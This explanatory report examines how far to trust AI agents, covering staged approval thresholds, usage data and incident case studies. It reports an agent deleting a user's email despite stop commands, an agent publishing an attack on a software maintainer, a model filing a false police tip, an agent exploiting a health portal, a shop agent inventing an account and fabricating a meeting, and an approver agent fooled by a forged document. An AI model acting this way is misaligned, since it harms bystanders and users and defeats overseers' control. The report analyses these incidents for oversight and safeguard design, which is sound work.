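In the first stage, the user must keep reading the inbox for a while, since the digest doesn't show what it left out. After that, the number of good results the user needs before moving to the next stage depends on how much harm a mistake does. A wrong label does about as much harm as the tentative calendar entry in the earlier arithmetic, where the agent could act without asking once it was right more than 80% of the time. A wrong reply is more like the client's invitation, where the threshold was 97.8%. To be 95% confident that the agent has reached those levels, the user needs to see 14 correct labels or 134 correct drafts in a row. At three drafts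 per weekday, 134 drafts take nine weeks. If one draft is wrong, the user needs 212 in total, which takes about 14 weeks.

These figures assume that errors are independent and that future mail resembles the mail in the test. Success with requests to move a meeting is not evidence that an agent can handle a client who wants to cancel a contract, so the agent should only draft replies to unusual messages. Many users could sensibly limit it to drafting for all their mail. Reading a short draft is usually faster than writing one, so they would still get much of the benefit.

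Users should move back a stage if a wrong message has reached someone. They should also do so when the model changes, a new app is connected or the job changes, because the earlier test no longer covers the agent's work. The same applies if they notice they are approving drafts without reading them, since the agent is then effectively sending mail by itself without having passed the test for doing so.

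ChatGPT's four permission settings don't match these stages well. None of them allows an agent to send only to known contacts, and labeling a message might count as editing a record, which can require approval. The user can write the limit into the standing instruction, but it then works only if the model obeys it. A workspace agent's separate rules for particular write actions match the stages better.

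### How users' habits change with experience

The best usage data comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which by default asks before every action. Anthropic compared new and experienced users in the same study in which 0.8% of sampled tool calls were judged irreversible. According to jc-aiwiki, a wiki that summarizes the study, users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with automatic approval about 20% of the time, while those with 750 or more did so over 40% of the time. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9%, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

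People may be learning to supervise the whole job instead of each step. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* supports this reading, reporting that experienced users interrupt when something seems unusual. But part of the rise in interruptions may come from the approval setting, because a user who reviews every step can stop the agent by refusing one, while a user who has turned on automatic approval has to interrupt. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the product enough to stay, and they may use it for different work. Anthropic notes that some of the increase in automatic approval may come from users adjusting the settings to suit preferences they already had.

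Interrupting works only if somebody is watching. The median turn (one stretch of work by the agent) took 45 seconds, so the programmer was probably still at the keyboard. Only the longest turns resemble background work. The 99.9th percentile turn length grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. OpenAI's new activity view lets users monitor, stop or redirect a dot's work, but they can't use it to stop an email that has already been sent. Someone who learned from coding to skip approvals and rely on interrupting would still skip approvals with a background agent, but wouldn't be watching to interrupt it.

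Anthropic concluded that people give agents less freedom than the agents can handle. CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that turn length grew smoothly rather than jumping with each new model, which suggests that existing models could do more than people let them. Anthropic also cited METR's estimate at the time that a model could handle tasks of about five hours. However, that estimate was for a 50% success rate, far below what a background agent needs, and a company that sells agents has an interest in concluding that users are too cautious.

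*Starting from a 97% Approval Rate* (August 2026) reports from Anthropic's data that users approved 97% of requests for single actions. The article treats this as a sign that people approve without looking. It may be, but a careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if the agent were usually right. The careful reviewer in the earlier checkpoint example approved 98.2% of actions. To tell whether users were reviewing carefully or approving out of habit, Anthropic would have to know how many of the approved actions were wrong. Logs record which button a user pressed, but not whether the user read the request or what the action later led to.

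### A shop run by an agent

Project Vend is better evidence of what happens over weeks and months. In 2025 Anthropic and the AI safety company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, decided what to stock, set the prices and dealt with customers on Slack. People from Andon Labs restocked the refrigerator and acted as the wholesaler. Claudius had to keep notes because the shop's full history was too long for its context window.

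The shop lost money. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that Claudius priced metal cubes without checking their cost and sold them at a loss. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. When someone offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius promised only to keep the request in mind. Employees also talked it into many discounts and some free goods.

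Claudius sometimes repeated mistakes after people pointed them out. An employee questioned the 25% staff discount because nearly all the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. During an episode in which it claimed to be a person in a blue blazer, Claudius also wrote notes about a meeting with Anthropic's security staff that never took place.

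The second phase went much better. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) names fixed procedures as one of the most effective changes. Before answering a request for a new product, Claudius now had to check the price and delivery time with its research tools. It then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic. It could also always see what it had paid for each item and collect a customer's payment before placing an order. Like the bank statement in the earlier receipts example, the research tools and recorded costs gave the model outside facts to check its answers against.

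Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, while refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable despite Cash. The two agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many of its blind spots. When an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts.

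Outsiders could also manipulate the approver. Anthropic let reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* test the shop. According to a passage from their account quoted on Hacker News, they presented an official-looking document in which the board suspended Cash's power to approve. Cash discussed it with Claudius and accepted it, and everything in the shop was free again.

Human approval covered only part of the risk. Claudius could not pay suppliers itself, so it had to check with a person before buying anything. But it could change selling prices on its own, and those prices caused many of the losses. An email agent that needs approval for payments but not for price quotes would have the same gap.

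It's unclear from the trial how much each change contributed, because Anthropic switched to newer models, rewrote the instructions and added tools in the same period, while employees were growing tired of pressing for discounts. Those employees were also unusually keen to trick the agent, and the models are now more than a year old. Still, requiring the agent to check the facts helped more than getting a second opinion from the same model, and the comparison is useful because both were tried in the same shop.

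### Deciding when to speak

When Claude Tag launched, a small classifier looked at each new Slack message separately and decided whether Claude should respond. Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* (August 2026) describes the replacement. Claude now considers the rest of the channel, its memory and its standing instructions, then decides whether to reply, start longer work in a thread, add the message to work already under way, or say nothing. In Anthropic's example, one engineer posts a theory about a bug and another posts the evidence for it. Neither message asks for help, and only someone who reads both can see that there is something to investigate.

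Anthropic reports that Claude became "roughly 30% better" at deciding when to respond and when not to. Without the starting figure, this could mean, for example, that wrong choices fell from 10% of messages to 7%, or that right choices rose from 60% to 78%. The figure also combines unwanted replies with missed chances to help, and a user may mind one far more than the other. Anthropic grades the choices against its own rubric, which covers how useful the comment is, how confident Claude is, and whether a person is better placed to answer.

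The direction of the result is believable, because the classifier lacked information that the decision required. It also fits the earlier argument that limiting what an agent can read may harm its judgment. To limit interruptions further, Anthropic has Claude stop following a channel where it repeatedly finds nothing to add, and lets any member turn off automatic replies there. But Claude's four options do not include asking whether anyone wants help. A needless reply in a group channel interrupts everyone who reads it, so a team with a busy channel may prefer that Claude wait for a tag.

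### What reviewers found in a few days

Ortiz, who had been skeptical of proactive agents, wrote one of the most favorable accounts on December 2, 2026. She set up a dot on her phone, gave it no further input, and began to receive notifications about things it had noticed, which she says "honestly amazed" her. Her account is good evidence that a self-initiated agent can find useful things without a standing instruction. She doesn't report how many alerts she received or what share were useless, which users would need to know when deciding whether to leave notifications on.

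TechRadar's *I closed my inbox and waited to see how the afternoon went* describes a narrower and more informative test. The reviewer had ChatGPT watch one inbox for messages that needed attention, stopped checking it for an afternoon, and received only three alerts. One was about a family member's message, which contained none of the keywords that ordinary email filters depend on. Another was about a message from the bank that turned out not to need a response. The reviewer still enjoyed the quiet afternoon. Three alerts are far too few to estimate a rate of false alarms, but the bank alert shows why a single unnecessary interruption can be acceptable, because the reviewer just opened one message and closed the inbox again.

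Hoeijmakers (2026), in *ChatGPT Dots*, was more reserved. He read OpenAI's announcement several times and still didn't see what was new, because he already had AI tools with access to his documents, mail and calendar. His business partner was immediately enthusiastic. After a few days with a dot, Hoeijmakers began to see a difference between asking an AI questions and giving it a continuing responsibility.

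Reviews this short can show whether an agent is pleasant and sometimes useful, but they will usually miss rare failures. If an agent makes one serious mistake a month on average, about 90% of the people who try it for three days will see none.

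## Incident reports: what went wrong and how it was found

Incident reports cover the rare, serious failures that a three-day review usually misses. Five cases from 2024 to 2026 are documented well enough to follow from the task to the response. Three involve software in everyday use, and two come from AI companies' internal runs.

### False headlines from a feature that only summarizes

Apple's iPhone software can condense several notifications from one app into a single one, and according to T3, it does this for news apps as well as for messages and social networks. A summary appears when notifications arrive, without a request from the user, much like an event-triggered run. The feature could read notifications and display text, but it could not send messages, delete files or spend money.

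In December 2024 an iPhone summary of a BBC headline began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself", which was false. Mangione was under arrest over the killing of a health insurance executive, and the 19-word headline described an angry outburst outside a court. Willison (2024) reports a second case, in which a *New York Times* headline about an international arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister became "Netanyahu arrested".

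These errors were easy to find because anyone could compare the summary with the published headline. The BBC complained to Apple the same month. The false headline had appeared beside the BBC's logo, so readers could easily blame the BBC. A write-up quoted in iDownloadBlog's *Apple has temporarily disabled notification summaries for news and entertainment* argues that the feature damaged trust in the BBC and in news generally, but it does not measure the damage.

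Apple first said the feature was in beta and promised clearer labels. Silicon UK's *Apple Suspends AI-Generated News Notifications After Errors* reports that Apple suspended the news summaries after the complaint. Telecoms Chamber's *Apple halts controversial AI news service* lists the other changes in the next software version: a warning about errors, italic type for summaries, and a way to turn them off from the lock screen. Apple brought news summaries back in iOS 26 in 2025, with a warning that they may change a headline's meaning.

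Willison understood that the summaries came from a small model running on the phone, which may partly explain the error, though the feature's beta status does not.

Requiring approval for consequential actions or limiting the feature to read-only access would not have helped, because it took no actions and already had read-only access. Willison concluded that headline summaries need human review, but a user who checked every summary against its headline would save no time. Excluding news from the summaries, as Apple did, prevents this particular harm. Showing the original headline under the summary would at least let readers catch the mistake.

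A morning digest can do similar harm on a smaller scale. If a client writes that a payment "may slip to Friday" and the digest summarizes this as "client won't pay," the user may send the client an angry reply. Summaries are low-stakes only if people open the original before acting on them.

### An inbox cleared after weeks of good results

Summer Yue is the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, where she works on making AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026, she wrote on X that her own OpenClaw agent had started deleting her email. TechBriefly (2026) reported that it deleted more than 200 messages.

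Yue had asked the agent to check another inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent ran on a Mac mini and used typed commands to read and discard mail in Gmail.

Willison (2026) describes a screenshot of the agent preparing to trash everything older than February 15 that wasn't on its list of messages to keep. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it to stop three times, but it kept issuing commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she stopped the agent by killing its processes.

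She noticed the failure within minutes because the agent posted its commands in the chat she was reading. The harm may have been partly reversible, since the visible commands moved messages to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps them for 30 days. Killing the processes ended the run but did nothing to prevent a similar one.

The screenshot is good evidence of what the agent did, but the explanation of why is Yue's own. She says the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the summary lost her instruction to wait. This is plausible, though it doesn't explain why the stop messages she sent during the deletions didn't work. Perhaps the program held new messages until the current run ended. If so, typing "stop" would have failed even with the original instruction intact.

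*Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, includes an AI-generated summary that describes the agent as ignoring Yue's commands. That suggests the model still had the rule in its input but didn't follow it, whereas Yue thought the rule was gone. A better model might fix the first problem, but it couldn't follow a rule that was missing from its input.

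Yue had tested the agent first, as the usual advice recommends, and it had worked well for weeks on what she called her "toy inbox". But a small inbox doesn't fill the context window, so the trial could not have exposed this failure however long it lasted. The simulated office documents in PROBE averaged about 1,400 tokens each. At that length, roughly 730 documents would fill even a million-token window, so an agent that reliably tidies an inbox of 100 messages could still fail on one with 5,000.

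A better trial runs the agent on the full, messy data but withholds permission to change anything. Google lets users grant an app read-only access to Gmail. With that access, Yue's agent could have worked through her real inbox and proposed what to do, and the worst result of a lost instruction would have been a list of bad suggestions.

A checkpoint in the program on every deletion would also have stopped it. A cap of 20 deletions per run would have saved at least 90% of the messages. The instruction to ask first gave no protection because it existed only as text in the agent's conversation. Yue was watching, understood the technology and objected almost immediately, but that didn't protect her messages either.

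### An attack on someone who never chose the agent

Unlike Yue, Scott Shambaugh had not chosen to use an agent. He is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts that has about 130 million downloads a month.

In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent calling itself MJ Rathbun sent the project a small change intended to make the code faster. Its anonymous operator later described the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. According to a copy of Shambaugh's follow-up post on Longterm Wiki, the agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, so it could not leak the operator's personal data. The operator also switched between models from several companies, so no single company saw everything the agent did.

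Matplotlib accepts new code only if a human can show that they understand it, so Shambaugh closed the agent's request. He called the closure routine in a passage quoted in Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026). The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written attacking him by name. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenClaw AI wrote and published 'hit piece' on a Python developer* reports that the post accused him of discrimination and hypocrisy, and that the agent later apologized.

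Shambaugh found out quickly because the agent posted the link in the discussion of its own request. The accusations harmed his reputation, and he had to spend time answering them. The operator came forward but didn't explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack.

The request, its rejection and the blog post were public, but the operator's role in the post is much less certain. Willison (2026) took the reply as a sign of the agent's autonomy, but outsiders can't easily rule out that a person suggested or approved the attack. The operator's anonymous account is weak evidence on that point.

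The virtual machine protected the operator but not Shambaugh. Even Meta's Rule of Two would apparently have allowed this agent to run unsupervised, because it read text from strangers and published text but had no private data. The rule targets prompt injection, which this incident did not require. Matplotlib's policy kept the code out of the library but did not apply to someone else's blog.

The programming task was very low-stakes. The project had labeled it a "Good first issue", meaning it was suitable for newcomers. The risk came from the agent's ability to publish anything it liked. Limiting it to submitting code, with no blog or free-form comments, would have prevented the attack.

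A checkpoint before publication would have worked only if the operator had read the post and cared about its effect on Shambaugh. An anonymous operator whose data is safe is barely affected by an unwanted action. If Horvitz's calculation counts only the operator's interests, it will permit many actions that harm other people. A company that sells an agent can impose limits its customers can't remove, but people who run open-source software on their own machines can remove them.

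### A false murder tip and a breached health portal

The remaining two cases come from an automated test at Anthropic and the training of an internal model at OpenAI. Neither agent was a personal assistant, so the cases don't show how often consumer products misbehave. They are useful because nobody noticed for weeks what the agents had done.

Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out on the live internet. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive. They did not prohibit submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

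On July 18, 2026, the model reached a page with a tip form for an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia. It wrote in the form that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description of a perpetrator. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

Anthropic discovered the false tip on September 28. The company told the police on October 7, or October 8 by its own account, and they found the tip in the site's records, already marked as spam. Nobody had forwarded it to investigators, so it probably wasted no detective's time, but it was stopped by the site's filtering rather than by any safeguard on the agent. In Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police department points out that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families.

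The police found the submission in their own records, which establishes the text and date of the tip. Anthropic thinks the model was probably just producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone, but says its view may change. The same investigation found other cases, which *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) groups into four kinds, including models that exploited a software flaw or got around a fee. Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations and built tools that blocked all the cases when it replayed them.

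Whoever writes a list of forbidden actions has to anticipate each way of doing harm, and this list left out the form. A program that blocked all submissions, except on sites the testers had approved, would have stopped the tip, and so would running the test on saved copies of the pages. Human approval would probably have worked too, since the form was short and anyone reading it would have asked what the model had seen. But an automated test that visits random pages usually has nobody there to approve each step. The task was also unconstrained, because the model, like an agent in a self-initiated run, chose its own goals on pages nobody had selected.

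In the Australian case, OpenAI gave an internal agent the more ordinary task of researching medical spending. According to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026), the company told the Australian public that the model was not subject to the same safeguards as its public products.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. Early on June 19, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It used the portal's public reporting interface to make the server carry out its instructions without an account or password. OpenAI told the government that the agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files,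 and created a small test file.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reports that the government agreed. The prime minister alleged that the agent had written files to an internal server. OpenAI did not confirm this in its published account in September, but the company's earlier email, released later, mentions the one test file. The breach still led to a government taskforce and a review by several agencies.

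In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized for both the access and its response. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, started fixing and hardening its systems.

The agent needed a tool that could download published tables but couldn't send arbitrary input to a server. Narrowing the topic would not have prevented the incident, because "research medical spending" is already a clear request that calls only for reading. Restricting the agent to a list of approved websites might not have worked either, because a person would likely put a public statistics portal on that list. A human reviewer shown one more query to a statistics site might well have approved it without recognizing the commands in it.

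Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that the company built after earlier incidents to detect attempts to break out of a test and unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks the tool call before the program runs it, ends the task and alerts a person. It isn't affected by fatigue, but it can only stop behavior that it recognizes.

### Why some failures take months to find

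The four incidents caused by agents differ enormously in how long they stayed hidden.

| Incident | Who noticed | Time until someone noticed | Further time until the affected party knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inbox deletion | The user, watching the chat | Minutes | None |
| Attack on Shambaugh | Shambaugh, through the agent's link | About a day at most | None |
| False police tip | Anthropic, reviewing its tests | 72 days | 9 or 10 days |
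| Medicare portal | OpenAI, reviewing old runs | Up to 54 days | 30 days |

Yue and Shambaugh found out quickly because the evidence appeared in front of them. In the other two cases, the evidence was in the companies' logs and in systems where the recipients had no reason to look, since a form marked as spam or an odd query to a public server attracts little attention. How serious the failures were doesn't explain why some were found sooner.

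The large number of runs made the search harder. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", which it began after a separate incident in July. Anthropic had similar trouble finding four earlier cases in which its models broke into outsiders' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the cases. That search missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth case, from January, which Anthropic found only in August.

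Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Claude found the same four cases and no others that were as serious. The result is reassuring, though it depends on Claude detecting misconduct by models of its own family.

In the Australian case, there were further delays after the breach was found. OpenAI had documented it internally by August 12 but didn't write to Services Australia until September 10. It says it wanted to finish investigating first and should have shared its early findings sooner. It sent the email to an inbox for public tips that staff checked once a day, and they read it almost 36 hours after it arrived. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details on September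 22.

Something similar could happen with a personal agent. For example, it might send a supplier the wrong delivery address. If the user doesn't check the sent folder and the supplier assumes the user wrote the email, both might learn of the mistake only when the goods fail to arrive. Requiring approval before sending might prevent this, but a user who already lets the agent send email without approval needs another way to discover mistakes.

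Individuals can check their agents more easily than the companies can. Most of a personal agent's runs do nothing consequential, so a user can read the program's own record of every message sent, form submitted and file deleted in a minute or two. With a line such as "1 form submitted: Philadelphia police", the user would have discovered the false tip that day. The record has to be stored where the agent can't change it, because otherwise the agent could hide its mistakes.

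### Why incidents give no failure rate

Incident reports aren't enough to calculate a failure rate, because they cover only some of the failures and give almost no information about the total number of runs, since people don't report successful ones. One deleted inbox would be alarming if 50 people had let OpenClaw tidy their mail, but much less so if half a million had.

Even a company with complete logs has to decide which runs to count when it calculates an incident rate. Anthropic's first search found three break-ins among about 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000. The wider search found four among 481 million, or one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower mainly because Anthropic added hundreds of millions of transcripts from other kinds of work, many of which gave the model no opportunity to break into anything. Neither rate measures how often an email agent will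 send something it shouldn't.

When the UK's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Because every run was counted, the test gives a rate of 21%, though with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. The testers had also deliberately enabled internet access and switched off the model's cybersecurity safeguards, so the rate applies only to that test and can't be used to predict how a calendar assistant would behave.

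The failures that become public are also unrepresentative. Yue's story spread partly because an alignment director had lost control of an agent, and Shambaugh could write about the attack for an audience that understood it. If an agent leaves a landlord's deadline out of a digest, the user may think they forgot it, so background agents' most common errors could be almost entirely missing from public reports. Striking incidents can also seem more common than they are, because dozens of articles may be based on a single post on X.

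Companies that look hard for problems and publish them will also appear worse than companies that do neither. More independent checking would help. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an organization that works on AI oversight, welcomed Anthropic's disclosure of its October cases but said it underlined the need for credible third-party verification.

This bias matters for the agents that reached consumers in autumn 2026. One of the earliest reported failures of a dot happened on stage at OpenAI's developer conference, when a presenter asked it for an update on overnight user testing. The dot acknowledged the request, fell silent for about ten seconds and then replied that it was still checking, according to The American Bazaar's *OpenAI’s new AI agent has a ‘slow morning’* (2026). The delay did no harm, and it made the news because an audience was watching.

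More serious mistakes may take longer to find. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false tip, and by December 5, dots had been available for only 67. If a dot had sent an equally obscure message on its first day, its user might still not know about it.
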